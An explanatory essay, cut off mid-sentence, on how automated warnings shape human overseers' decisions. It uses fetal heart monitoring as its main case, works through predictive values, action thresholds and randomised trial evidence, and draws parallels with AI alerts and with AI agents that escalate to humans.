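# How Automated Warnings Change What Human Overseers Do, from Fetal Monitoring to AI Alerts

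## What a warning signal is, and how fetal monitoring became routine

An automated warning is a signal from a machine to a person that something may be wrong with a process in that person's care. Examples include smoke detectors, cockpit alarms, bedside monitors and programs that mark suspicious X-rays for a radiologist. The person who receives the signal, the overseer, watches the process and can step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines human oversight of AI systems as one or more people monitoring what the system does and intervening when they judge that a risk calls for it. The paper counts automated warnings among the tools that can help, and it measures success by how much rarer or milder harm becomes.

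Electronic fetal monitoring, in which a machine continuously records an unborn baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions, is a well-documented case of automated warnings. It is the most common obstetric procedure in the United States, according to *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), the current guideline of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG).

A warning signal is meant to reveal a hidden state, such as a baby running short of oxygen. A device detects something that tends to accompany that state and turns it into a signal. An overseer notices the signal, interprets it and acts, perhaps by turning the mother on her side or calling for a caesarean. The device can also have direct effects (a wired monitor makes it harder for a woman in labour to move about), but the signal can change the outcome for the baby and the mother only through what somebody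 does in response.

A good signal can still be useless if the action that follows it doesn't work. For years staff gave mothers extra oxygen when the baby's heart tracing looked worrying. A 2021 meta-analysis of 16 randomised trials found that oxygen during labour did not improve the acidity of the baby's blood at birth. ACOG now recommends against it as a routine response unless the mother is short of oxygen.

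### Terms for signals and for what people do with them

An alert is an automated signal to the overseer that something may be wrong, such as a message on the ward screen that the baby's heart has slowed. An uncertainty flag signals that the system cannot determine whether something is wrong or how certain its output is. An example is a message that the heartbeat is too faint to count.

Suppose the hidden state is acidaemia, a build-up of acid in the baby's blood after a long or repeated shortage of oxygen. An alert is a hit if the baby is acidaemic and a false alarm if the baby is healthy. Silence is a miss if the baby is acidaemic and a correct silence if the baby is healthy. Sensitivity is the share of acidaemic babies for whom the alert sounds, and specificity is the share of healthy babies for whom it stays silent.

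Neither number tells a midwife what she most wants to know when the alert goes off, which is how likely it is that this baby is in trouble. That is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that correspond to a real problem. It depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the problem is among all the babies watched, before anyone sees a signal:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

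ACOG cites an AI program for reading fetal heart tracings that had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 78% for marked acidaemia (a pH below 7.05 in blood from the umbilical artery). If one baby in 100 were that acidaemic, a rate chosen here for simplicity, then in 10,000 labours the program would flag 79 of the acidaemic babies and miss 21. Of the other 9,900 babies, it would correctly give no alert for 7,722 and raise false alarms for 2,178. Only 79 of its 2,257 alerts would be right, a positive predictive value of 3.5%. If one baby in ten were acidaemic, about 29% of the same program's alerts would be right. Delivering every baby it flagged in the first example would mean intervening in more than a fifth of labours and still missing about a fifth of the acidaemic babies.

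Four more terms describe the overseer's behaviour. Compliance is acting when the alert sounds, as when a midwife calls the obstetrician as soon as a slow-heart alarm goes off. Reliance is not checking when the alert is silent, as when she stays with another patient because nothing has sounded. An overseer can easily do one without the other. *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice* (De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues, 2025) cites an example of reliance from a focus-group study of midwives, in which "babysitter" was among the roles that the monitor played on the ward.

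Automation bias means relying on an automated signal, or on the absence of one, despite better available evidence. During labour, a sensor on the mother's abdomen can pick up her pulse instead of the baby's, especially while she is pushing, when her heart speeds up into the baby's range. ACOG describes a study of the pushing stage in which the recorded heart rate rose together with contractions 12% of the time with external sensors, but only 4% with an electrode on the baby's scalp. The gap suggests that in about 8% of cases the external sensors may have been recording the mother's heart. A midwife who trusts the healthy-looking line even though a clip on the mother's finger shows the same rate is showing automation bias.

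Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond to alerts more slowly or less often after many have proved false or useless. A nurse who has walked to the same bed ten times for a slipped sensor may be slower to respond to the eleventh alarm.

### How the fetal monitor works

The usual fetal monitor has two sensors on the mother's abdomen. One uses ultrasound echoes to measure the baby's heart rate, and the other records how often contractions come and how long they last. If the ultrasound signal is poor, staff can attach a small spiral wire to the baby's scalp once the waters have broken and pick up the heart's electrical activity directly. Either way, the machine draws a continuous graph of heart rate and contractions called a cardiotocograph, or CTG. Clinicians also call it the tracing or the strip.

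Fetal monitoring tracks the heart rate because the baby's brain speeds it up and slows it down through two opposing sets of nerves, and the balance between them depends partly on oxygen. A change in the heart rate may therefore reveal a shortage of oxygen before it has lasted long enough to make the blood acidic. This condition, acidaemia, is associated with brain injury in newborns and with cerebral palsy. Staff who see the shortage early could correct it or deliver the baby before harm is done. ACOG says only that the heart rate can "theoretically" show whether a baby is well oxygenated.

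Someone reading the tracing looks at the baseline heart rate, variability (small irregular fluctuations around the baseline), accelerations (temporary rises) and decelerations (temporary drops). The timing and shape of the drops matter. A gradual drop that reaches its lowest point after the peak of the contraction is a late deceleration, and suggests that too little blood is getting through the placenta. An abrupt drop is a variable deceleration, and suggests a squeezed umbilical cord. A gradual drop that mirrors the contraction is an early deceleration, and is compatible with a normal tracing.

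The monitor replaced intermittent listening. Doctors and midwives had long listened to the baby's heart through a stethoscope, from 1895 through the Pinard horn, and many now use a hand-held ultrasound device. *Intermittent auscultation versus continuous fetal monitoring* describes the usual schedule as one minute of listening straight after a contraction, every 15 to 30 minutes in active labour and every five minutes while the mother is pushing. In active labour, a midwife therefore hears the heart between 3 and 7% of the time. The monitor's great attraction was that it recorded the rest as well, but this produced many observations that nobody had learned to interpret. An article in Newsday points out that no one before had observed the fetal heartbeat continually through a whole labour, and that fetal distress went from an infrequent diagnosis to a common one.

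### Three tiers, one of them a remainder

In 2008 ACOG and two partner bodies recommended a three-tier system for sorting tracings, which is still the standard one in the United States.

A Category I tracing is normal. The baseline heart rate is between 110 and 160 beats a minute, the variability is moderate (swings of 6 to 25 beats), and there are no late or variable decelerations. This pattern strongly predicts that the baby's blood is normal at that moment, and staff continue ordinary care.

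Category III tracings are abnormal and make up less than 1% of all tracings. A tracing is in this category if it has no variability along with either a slow baseline heart rate or recurrent late or variable decelerations. It is also in this category if it has a sinusoidal pattern, a smooth wave of three to five cycles a minute that lasts 20 minutes or more. Staff must try to correct the cause at once and, if that fails, deliver the baby quickly.

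Category II is defined as every tracing "not categorized as category I or category III", with a list of examples. It includes a heart rate that is merely fast, one that has dropped for eight minutes, and one with repeated late decelerations but some variability left. According to ACOG, these tracings do not predict abnormal fetal blood, but there isn't enough evidence to put them in either of the other categories.

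A Category II, or indeterminate, tracing works as an uncertainty flag. Staff learn that the tracing could not be classified as normal or abnormal, but not which is more likely or by how much. ACOG asks them to evaluate, keep monitoring and re-evaluate, and to try simple measures before a caesarean. These include moving the mother, giving her fluids or reducing the drugs that drive contractions. ACOG's flow chart sets no time limit for these steps because data are lacking.

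The doubtful group also includes babies in danger. In a comparison at a single hospital, with only 24 acidaemic babies, 12% of them had a Category III tracing, while a rival scheme with five colour-coded tiers put 79% of them in its orange or red tiers. The sample is too small to settle which scheme is better, but it suggests that many babies in danger fall outside the category marked abnormal. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* (2025), a review of the technology, adds that American hospitals adopted the three tiers almost universally without the usual studies of whether they improved anything.

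### How the monitor spread

Thacker (1989), in *The Impact of Technology Assessment and Medical Malpractice on the Diffusion of Medical Technologies*, traces the fetal monitor to the obstetrician Edward Hon, who in 1957 reported recording the fetal heart's electrical signal from the mother's abdomen. Two years later Hon described a very slow heartbeat in a dying fetus. He made the first scalp electrode in his home workshop and went to the delivery room at three in the morning to test it.

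Fetal monitoring was spreading fast by 1969. American hospitals had about 1,000 monitoring systems in 1972, and in a 1976 survey 278 of 279 obstetric training programmes used them. In another survey that year, 77% of physicians thought monitors should be used in every labour. The earliest of the nine randomised trials that Thacker reviewed date from 1976. Until then, the evidence for monitoring came largely from hospitals where deaths fell and newborns were healthier as monitoring increased. Those comparisons had no control group, so they could not separate the effect of monitoring from that of other changes.

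Thacker attributes the monitor's rapid spread mostly to how well it suited doctors' existing beliefs and working habits. Doctors in the 1970s regarded oxygen shortage as a major cause of death and disability in newborns. The monitor was easy to learn, required little change in how they worked and replaced listening to the fetal heartbeat, which depended on nurses' skill. Teaching hospitals adopted it first, and their trainees then qualified with little experience of listening. Thacker thinks fear of lawsuits probably did more to sustain the spread than to start it.

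Public money also helped fetal monitoring spread. The US National Institutes of Health gave nearly $1 million between 1971 and 1975 to develop the technology at the University of Southern California, but did not fund the randomised trials. A manufacturer was also paying for research at the university.

Regulation did little to limit the spread of fetal monitors. States at the time reviewed hospitals' equipment purchases above $150,000. Cohen and Cohodes (1982) point out in *Certificate of Need and Low Capital-Cost Medical Technology* that a fetal monitor cost $8,000 to $12,000, so hospitals could buy one after another without review. Manufacturers sold about 2,000 in 1978 alone. From 1976, federal law required proof that medical devices were effective, but regulators generally took "effective" to mean that a device does what its maker claims. Thacker notes that for a fetal monitor, this implies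 testing whether it records the heart rate reliably. Such a test covers the first link of the chain, from hidden state to signal, but not whether monitoring helps the baby.

Thacker and H. D. Banta published the first formal assessment of electronic fetal monitoring in 1979, when hospitals were already using it in nearly half of American births. They found too little evidence of benefit and some reason to worry about safety. A federal consensus panel concluded the same year that listening to the fetal heartbeat intermittently was acceptable in all pregnancies. *Electronic Fetal Monitoring* (2002), a retrospective on the 1979 assessment, describes aggressive attacks on the work and on Thacker and Banta's skill and integrity.

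Use of electronic fetal monitoring kept rising regardless. *Electronic Fetal Monitoring in Relation to Cesarean Section Delivery, for Live Births* (Placek, Keppel and colleagues, 1984) reports a rate of 47.7% in a national survey of births in 1980. *ACOG Recommendations for Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (Coughlin and Huntzinger, 2005) gives figures for three later years. Two analyses of national birth data, *Electronic Fetal Monitoring in the United States* (Ananth, Chauhan and colleagues, 2013) and *Electronic fetal heart rate monitoring and its relationship to neonatal and infant mortality* (Chen and colleagues, 2011), extend the figures to 2004.

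| Year | Births covered | Share monitored | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Upstate New York | 47% | Thacker |
| 1980 | US, in hospital | 47.7% | Placek and colleagues |
| 1986 | New York State | 75% | Thacker |
| 1988 | US | 62% | Coughlin and Huntzinger |
| 1990 | US, single babies | 73.4% | Ananth and colleagues |
| 1992 | US | 74% | Coughlin and Huntzinger |
| 2002 | US | 85% | Coughlin and Huntzinger |
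| 2004 | US, single babies | 85.7% | Ananth and colleagues |
| 2004 | US, single babies | 89% | Chen and colleagues |

The two figures for 2004 differ slightly, perhaps because Ananth and colleagues left out babies with malformations and births outside 24 to 44 weeks. ACOG's October 2025 guideline says that nearly 90% of pregnant patients in the United States have electronic monitoring in labour, but it takes that figure from Chen and colleagues, so the figure is two decades old.

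According to *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* (Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), this monitoring was originally meant to prevent cerebral palsy and deaths around birth. The trials have shown neither effect, though they found half as many newborn seizures, but also more caesareans.

### Where the comparison with AI alerts is weakest

The classic fetal monitor draws a line but issues no warning, so a person has to decide whether the line is worrying. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* treats this as the first stage of the technology, and systems that interpret the tracing by computer and send out alerts as the second. Most AI alerts are of the second kind. For example, a program interprets a brain scan and marks it as a probable haemorrhage, and the radiologist has to decide how to respond.

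ACOG's list of the monitor's limitations includes poor agreement between different readers of the same tracing, and between one reader's first and second readings. A needless caesarean after a tracing may result from a fault in the recording, the reading or the decision to operate, and birth statistics can't separate these causes. Hon blamed the people more than the machine. According to Newsday, he complained that colleagues were "dropping the knife with each drop in the fetal heart rate."

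An AI alert interprets the data for the overseer. This removes the disagreement between human readers, but it may also leave the overseer with less to examine and fewer grounds for disagreeing. The history of the classic fetal monitor doesn't show how people behave in that position. It is a better guide to the later steps, when someone with a doubtful signal has to choose between waiting and acting. Computer programs that read the tracing and raise the alarm themselves are a closer parallel for how a machine's interpretation affects people on the same ward.

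## When a warning should change a decision, in theory

After receiving a signal, an overseer can act or wait. The better choice depends on how likely a real problem is given that signal, how much acting would help if there is a problem, and how much harm it would do if there isn't. Decision theory combines these into a rule simple enough to apply by hand.

### From an alert to a probability

Suppose a problem affects 2 cases in 1,000, and an alarm for it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 100,000 cases, the alarm sounds for 180 of the 200 with the problem and for 9,980 of the 99,800 without it. Its positive predictive value is therefore 180 ÷ 10,160, or about 1.8%.

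The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the alarm sounds, the odds of a real problem are 2 to 998, or 1 to 499. An alert is nine times as likely in a real case (90%) as in a healthy one (10%). Multiplying the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives 9 to 499, which is again a probability of 1.8%. Silence is a ninth as likely in a real case (10%) as in a healthy one (90%), so it lowers the odds to 1 to 4,491, a probability of about 0.02%.

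The alert has therefore made a real problem about nine times as likely as before, and it is still false 98 times in 100.

### From a probability to an action

Let p be the probability of a real problem. Let B be the benefit of acting when the problem is real, compared with leaving it alone, and H the harm of acting when there is no problem. On average, acting gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H. It is worthwhile when

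p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H ÷ (H + B).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Pauker and his colleagues introduced the idea to medicine in 1975 as a "therapeutic threshold", for patients who may have a disease when no useful test remains. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the same threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H). They add that doctors have made little use of the model because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice.

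Suppose a needed intervention does 50 times as much good as a needless one does harm. The overseer should then act only if the chance that intervention is needed is above 1/51, or 2.0%, so she should ignore the 1.8% alert. If the good is 100 times the harm, the threshold is 1/101, or 1.0%, and she should act on it. Acting on all 10,160 alerts would mean 180 needed interventions and 9,980 needless ones. If each needless intervention counts as one unit of harm, the total harm is 9,980 units, while the total good is 9,000 units in the first case and 18,000 in the second. Good and harm balance when a needed intervention does about 55 times as much good as a needless one does harm.

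So a low positive predictive value is not in itself a reason to ignore an alert. People sensibly leave a building when a fire alarm sounds, even if they expect it to be false, because leaving takes little effort.

B has to include the chance that the action works. If it never does, as seems to be true of giving extra oxygen to mothers who aren't short of it, B is zero, the threshold is 100%, and no alert could justify the action. The threshold also depends on which action the alert is meant to prompt. A tracing that indicates a small probability of trouble may justify turning a woman on her side, which does very little harm, but it falls far short of justifying a caesarean.

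### Cerebral palsy after a worrying tracing

Nelson, Dambrosia and colleagues (1996) provided real numbers for the fetal monitor in *Uncertain Value of Electronic Fetal Monitoring in Predicting Cerebral Palsy*. Among 155,636 children born in four California counties between 1983 and 1985, they identified 95 with moderate or severe cerebral palsy who were single births, weighed at least 2,500 grams at birth and survived to age three. They compared these children with 378 others chosen at random from the same population. Staff had used the fetal monitor for 78 of the children with cerebral palsy and 300 of the others.

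The worrying findings were repeated late decelerations, reduced variability, or both. Doctors had noted them for 21 of the 78 children with cerebral palsy (27%) and 28 of the 300 without it (9.3%). As a test for later cerebral palsy, the monitor therefore had a sensitivity of 27%, a specificity of about 91%, and a likelihood ratio near 3. The base rate of cerebral palsy was only 0.67 per 1,000. Nelson and colleagues estimated that, among all monitored births of this kind in the four counties, 10,791 babies had worrying tracings and 21 of those babies (0.19%) had cerebral palsy. They call the other 99.8% the "false positive rate". This is the share of worrying tracings that were false alarms, and it is easy to confuse with the share of children without cerebral palsy who had a worrying tracing, which was 9.3%.

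They then asked how many needless interventions would accompany each child helped. If oxygen shortage during birth had caused all these cases and intervention always worked, the answer was 516. If it had caused only a fifth of them, towards the upper end of the estimates they cite, the answer was 2,324 (nearer 2,600 without their rounding of 3.6 children to four). These figures are also break-even values of B/H, so operating on every worrying tracing makes sense only if preventing one case of cerebral palsy is worth more than 516, or 2,324, times the harm of a needless caesarean. Nelson and colleagues report that 4.1% of caesareans during labour lead to major complications, chiefly serious bleeding. At that rate, about 21 women would have major complications after 516 operations, and about 95 after 2,324.

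Some people might accept the lower figure, given how severe the disability can be. But both figures hold only if the intervention works every time, and Nelson and colleagues knew of none that had been shown to prevent cerebral palsy in babies born at term. Among the children in their study with worrying tracings, doctors had delivered 10 of the 21 with cerebral palsy by caesarean, and 10 of the 28 without it. This comparison gives no sign that caesareans protected the babies, but the numbers are far too small to rule out protection, and doctors may have operated on the worst cases.

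The study relied on what doctors wrote in the birth records, without the tracings themselves or a standard definition of the patterns, and it had no reliable information on how long the patterns lasted. A more basic problem is that its figures would count a baby saved from brain damage by a prompt caesarean as a false alarm, so 0.19% may understate how often the tracing signalled danger. But only a very large correction would matter much, since the share would still be only about 0.4% if intervention had prevented as many cases as it failed to prevent.

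The choice of which problem the warning is meant to detect matters more. *Intrapartum Fetal Monitoring* (Arnold and Gawrys, 2020) gives the monitor a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 69% for acidosis, with about a third of its warnings correct. That is far more than the one in 500 for cerebral palsy, mainly because acidosis is much more common. But this also means that most babies with acidosis can't go on to develop cerebral palsy, so acting on a correct warning has a smaller benefit. Combining the probability for one problem with the benefit for the other therefore makes the threshold badly wrong.

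### Two detectors in series

An overseer usually checks other evidence before acting on an alert. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled this arrangement for flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories. An alarm monitors the process, and when it sounds, a person examines the data, confirms or rejects the warning, and acts. They treated the alarm and the person as two detectors that receive noisy, partly overlapping evidence.

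Sorkin and Woods used signal detection theory, which separates a detector's ability to tell real problems from healthy cases from its cut-off, the strength of evidence at which it reports a problem. Lowering the cut-off catches more real problems and raises more false alarms, but doesn't change the detector's ability to tell the two apart. Designers usually choose the cut-off that gives the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not best for the alarm and the person together.

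The running example shows why. The benefit is still 50 times the harm, but the designer can now choose between the setting already described and a stricter one for the same device, which catches 59% of real problems and sounds for 1% of healthy cases. One device can have both settings if its evidence follows the usual bell curves. One overseer acts on every alert. Another first checks each alert against separate evidence, which confirms 90% of real problems and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. The table gives benefits minus harms for 100,000 cases, in units of H, and subtracts nothing for the checking itself.

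| Alarm setting | Alerts | Overseer acts on every alert | Overseer checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (90% caught, 10% false alarms) | 10,160 | −980 | +7,102 |
| Strict (59% caught, 1% false alarms) | 1,116 | +4,902 | +5,210 |

The strict setting is better for an overseer who obeys every alarm, and the lenient setting is better for one who checks them. The overseer who checks can discard most of the false alarms, but she can't catch a problem that didn't set off the alarm. Checking takes time, though, and the lenient setting requires about 9,000 more checks. If each check does more than about a fifth as much harm as a needless intervention, the strict setting is better for her too. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommend tuning the alarm to the operator's workload.

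An ideal overseer would also move her own cut-off, accepting weaker evidence after an alert and demanding stronger evidence after silence. Earlier research suggested that people do this but adjust too little, according to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022).

### What an uncertainty flag is worth

A signal is valuable to the extent that it improves decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines this value as the gain in expected payoff for an ideal decision-maker who receives the signal on top of what she already knows. If she would make the same decision whatever the signal showed, its value is zero.

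By this measure, even the alarm in the running example can be worthless. The probability of a real problem is 1.8% if the alarm sounds and 0.02% if it doesn't, so the alarm can change her decision only if her action threshold lies between those two values, which means that B is between about 55 and 4,491 times H. If B is smaller than that, she would never intervene on the alarm alone, and if B is larger, she would intervene in every case, even without an alarm.

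Suppose the same device sometimes returns an "uncertain" result. If it does so equally often in real and healthy cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at the base rate of 0.2%, so the overseer should do what they would have done without monitoring. A flag that is twice as common in real cases raises the probability only to 0.4%. Some flags are more useful because they qualify another signal. For example, a "low confidence" mark on an alert changes the decision if it lowers the probability from 1.8% to 0.8% and the threshold for acting is 1.0%.

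Otherwise a flag has to earn its value by prompting a second check. Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when checking pays in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, above the "test-treatment" threshold she should treat at once, and only between them should she test. For a check that costs c, confirms a share s of real problems and wrongly confirms a share f of healthy cases, the limits are

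testing threshold = (f × H + c) ÷ (f × H + s × B)

test-treatment threshold = [(1 − f) × H − c] ÷ [(1 − f) × H + (1 − s) × B].

Suppose B is 50 times H, and a check is right 90% of the time both when there is a problem and when there isn't. If the burden of the check is a tenth of H, it is worth doing when the probability of a problem is between 0.44% and 13.6%. The alert with a 1.8% probability therefore justifies a check, though not intervention on its own.

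The uninformative flag, at 0.2%, falls below it. Even with no burden, a check of this quality would be pointless, since a positive result would raise the probability to only 1.8%, and acting requires 2.0%. A positive result from a better check, right 95% of the time in both groups, would raise it to 3.7%. That check would be worth doing if its burden were less than about a twentieth of H. After silence, a positive result from the same check would raise the probability to only 0.4%. With the better check, the flag is useful because it picks out the cases that the alarm hasn't already cleared. So a flag has value only if it can move the probability across the threshold for acting, or can trigger a check that does so and is easy enough to be worth doing.

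An indeterminate tracing meets this condition only if the ward has such a check, and the available checks vary in usefulness. Arnold and Gawrys report that measuring the acidity of blood from the baby's scalp takes 18 minutes on average, fails to give an adequate sample 10% of the time, and is rarely done in American hospitals. Measuring lactate in the scalp blood takes two minutes but has not improved outcomes for newborns. A simpler check is to stimulate the baby's scalp and see whether the heart speeds up, which is a sign that the baby does not have acidosis.

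Designers of automated systems have arrived at similar rules. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, use two cut-offs on a program's confidence score, so that it accepts or rejects the clear cases and sends the ambiguous ones to a person. In their simulations, extra review eventually adds very little. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers an AI agent that can pass its work to a stronger one. At the last step, it should do so if its own chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the stronger agent's chance of being right, γ is the loss from asking and L is the loss from an error. If an error is four times as bad as asking, this threshold is 75% when the stronger agent is always right and 65% when it is right 90% of the time.

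### How far the assumptions hold

All of these calculations assume that B and H are known. For a caesarean, they depend partly on values, so two women with the same tracing may weigh the operation differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's own weighting of harm in the formula, so the threshold can vary from patient to patient. An obstetrician who expects to be sued for a missed case but not for a needless operation may apply a lower threshold than either woman would choose.

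They also warn against double counting. The standard formula needs the probability of a hidden condition and, separately, the consequences of treating it. During labour, cerebral palsy is the outcome that treatment is supposed to prevent, not the hidden condition. For such cases, they propose treating if the risk of the outcome without treatment exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of outcomes that treatment prevents. For the monitor, the decision again depends mainly on how often a caesarean prevents cerebral palsy, which nobody has established.

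An operator who can run the same tasks with and without intervention can measure how often intervention helps and how often it does harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Intervention Paradox* with AI agents and a "critic", a language model that watched each agent and stepped in when it predicted failure. They measured the share of failing runs that intervention rescued (r) and the share of successful runs that it spoiled (d). Intervention helps overall if the agent's usual failure rate exceeds d ÷ (r + d). This has the same form as the action threshold but applies to a policy rather than a single alert. The critic was accurate, giving a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one about 94% of the time. Yet on one set of questions, its interventions cut an agent's success rate from 64% to 38%. On a set of simulated household tasks, interventions in a pilot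 of 50 rescued about 12% of failing runs and spoiled 56% of successful ones, which put the threshold at 82%. The agent's failure rate was higher, at 89%, and intervention helped slightly.

This supports the claim in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that even a good estimate of risk is not enough to decide whether to intervene. The overseer also needs to know how much the particular intervention would help, and the warning has to come while recovery is still possible.

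Independence is a more fragile assumption. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) imagine a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI system who each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, a patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. A second flag raises that to 83.1% if the doctor and the system draw on unrelated evidence. If the system has only reprocessed what the doctor already saw, the chance stays at 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the agreement as independent confirmation will be far too confident.

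In their model, a person who makes this mistake always gains from AI advice if she already knows less than half of the system's evidence. If she knows more than half, a weak system leaves her worse off than she would be alone, and only a sufficiently strong one helps. Their example of high overlap is an expert and a program reading the same X-ray, and a midwife and a program reading the same tracing would be another. Similarly, in an experiment reported in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, people and an automated alarm jointly watched a system for faults, and they detected faults less well together when their information overlapped more. The overseer who checks first in the table above does better because her check gives her separate evidence. If it merely repeats the alarm's reading, her loss under the lenient setting returns to 980.

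The model also assumes that the overseer is calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. If she believes that the problem affects 10 cases in 1,000 when it affects 2, she will treat the 1.8% risk after an alert as an 8% risk and intervene when she should wait.

AI systems that decide when to ask for help need calibration too. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that a consistent bias in a system's confidence, in either direction, raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it more. They then gave eight language models decisions such as whether a loan application would succeed, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each case. Some models asked a human for help in half of cases when that accuracy was as low as about 53%, while others still asked in more than half when it was above 90%. Model size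 and family did not predict the difference. The same request for help therefore implies a different probability of error depending on which model makes it, and an overseer would have to learn what probability each model's requests imply before comparing them with a threshold.

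## Randomised trials of fetal monitoring against listening

Randomised trials can show whether fetal monitoring helps, even though nobody knows how often a caesarean prevents cerebral palsy. These trials assign women at random to a fetal monitor or to a midwife who listens at intervals, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. A difference in outcomes for mothers and babies then reflects the whole process, from the monitor's signal to how staff read it to any operation that follows. However, a disappointing result doesn't show which of those steps failed.

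Staff checked the baby's heartbeat in both groups, and no trial has compared the monitor with not checking the heartbeat at all. The trials can therefore show whether a continuous record is better than careful listening, but not whether checking the heartbeat is worthwhile.

### The pooled results

The standard summary is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review, *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017), covers 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Twelve compared the monitor with listening. The other, from Lund in Sweden, compared continuous with intermittent use of the monitor and found no clear difference in caesareans.

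In the table, the risk ratio is the rate in the monitored group divided by the rate in the listening group, so 0.50 means the monitored group's rate was half the listening group's. The 95% interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes 1, the monitor might raise the rate or lower it. The rates with listening are pooled from the trials, and the rates with the monitor are those rates multiplied by the risk ratio.

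| Outcome | Number studied (trials) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Per 1,000 with listening | Per 1,000 with the monitor | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death around birth | 33,513 (11) | 0.86 (0.59–1.24) | 3.4 | 2.9 | Low |
| Newborn seizures | 32,386 (9) | 0.50 (0.31–0.80) | 3.0 | 1.5 | Moderate |
| Cerebral palsy | 13,252 (2) | 1.75 (0.84–3.63) | 2.6 | 4.5 | Low |
| Caesarean | 18,861 (11) | 1.63 (1.29–2.07) | 36 | 59 | Low |
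| Birth with forceps or vacuum | 18,615 (10) | 1.15 (1.01–1.33) | 102 | 118 | Low |

The evidence that the monitor prevents seizures is graded "moderate", which means that further research is likely to have an important effect on confidence in the estimate and may change it. The evidence that it causes caesareans is graded "low", which means that further research is likely to change the estimate. The contrast is sharper in the two trials that Alfirevic and colleagues rated as high quality. In those trials, the risk ratio for seizures was 0.40 (0.21–0.77), while the risk ratio for caesareans was 1.27 (0.88–1.83), an interval that includes the possibility of no increase.

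The evidence that the monitor changed what staff did is much firmer. Across 11 trials, 241 monitored women had a caesarean because the baby had an abnormal heart rate or acidic blood, compared with 96 in the listening groups. The risk ratio was 2.38 (1.89–3.01), and all 11 trials found an increase. The largest contribution came from *A prospective comparison of selective and universal electronic fetal monitoring*, a 1986 study in which a Dallas hospital alternated monthly between monitoring everyone and monitoring only high-risk women. Among low-risk women, these caesareans rose from 28 in 7,330 under selective monitoring to 64 in 7,288 under universal monitoring, while deaths were 5 and 4 respectively.

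Part of the explanation is that staff see more worrying signs when they use a monitor. In a Copenhagen trial, *Intrapartum fetal heart rate monitoring in a combined low- and high-risk population* (1986), staff found significantly more abnormal heart-rate patterns in the monitored group. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so about as many babies should have been in trouble in each.

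### Fifteen caesareans for each seizure prevented, or eleven

Monitoring 667 women prevents one newborn seizure and causes 15 additional caesareans, according to Dakkak and colleagues, who take both figures from Alfirevic and colleagues. Doctors often quote the trade-off in this form. If 3 babies in 1,000 have seizures with listening and monitoring halves that rate, it prevents 1.5 seizures per 1,000 women, or one for every 667 monitored (interval 484 to 1,667). At the pooled rate of 3.6%, about 24 of those 667 women would have a caesarean with listening, and a 63% increase adds 15.

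*How does electronic fetal heart rate monitoring affect labor and delivery outcomes* (Barstow, Gauer and Jamieson, 2010) gives an older version of the same estimate, 628 women and 11 caesareans, taken from the 2006 edition of the Cochrane review. The number of women has barely changed since then, but the caesarean estimate has risen from one extra operation per 58 women to one per 44.

The method of averaging can explain much of this. The later edition added only one trial, with 100 women, so new evidence can't explain much. Adding up all the women in the older trials gives a caesarean rate of 5.25% with the monitor and 3.52% with listening, a gap of one woman in 58. The newer figure instead applies an average of the trials' risk ratios to the listening rate. One trial from Dublin supplied more than two-thirds of the women in the caesarean comparison but has only 15% of the weight in that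 average. Its increase in caesareans was among the smallest, so giving it less weight makes the estimated increase with the monitor larger.

Both estimates start from caesarean rates that are low by recent standards. Barstow and colleagues give the American rate in 2008 as 32.3%. Alfirevic and colleagues calculate that if 15% of women had caesareans with listening, and the monitor still raised the rate by 63%, preventing one seizure would mean 61 extra caesareans. This assumes that the proportional increase stays the same as the starting rate rises, which no trial has tested at modern rates. But Barstow and colleagues report that the increase was greatest in trials where caesareans were already more common.

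### Four trials that differ

The pooled figures combine trials with very different set-ups and results. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Fetal heart rate monitoring and cesarean delivery rate*, Haverkamp and colleagues ran the first, reporting in 1976 on 483 high-risk women in Denver. They attached a monitor to the women in both groups, but in the listening group they turned it off at the bedside and recorded the tracing on a covered machine in the hallway, where the staff caring for the woman couldn't see it.

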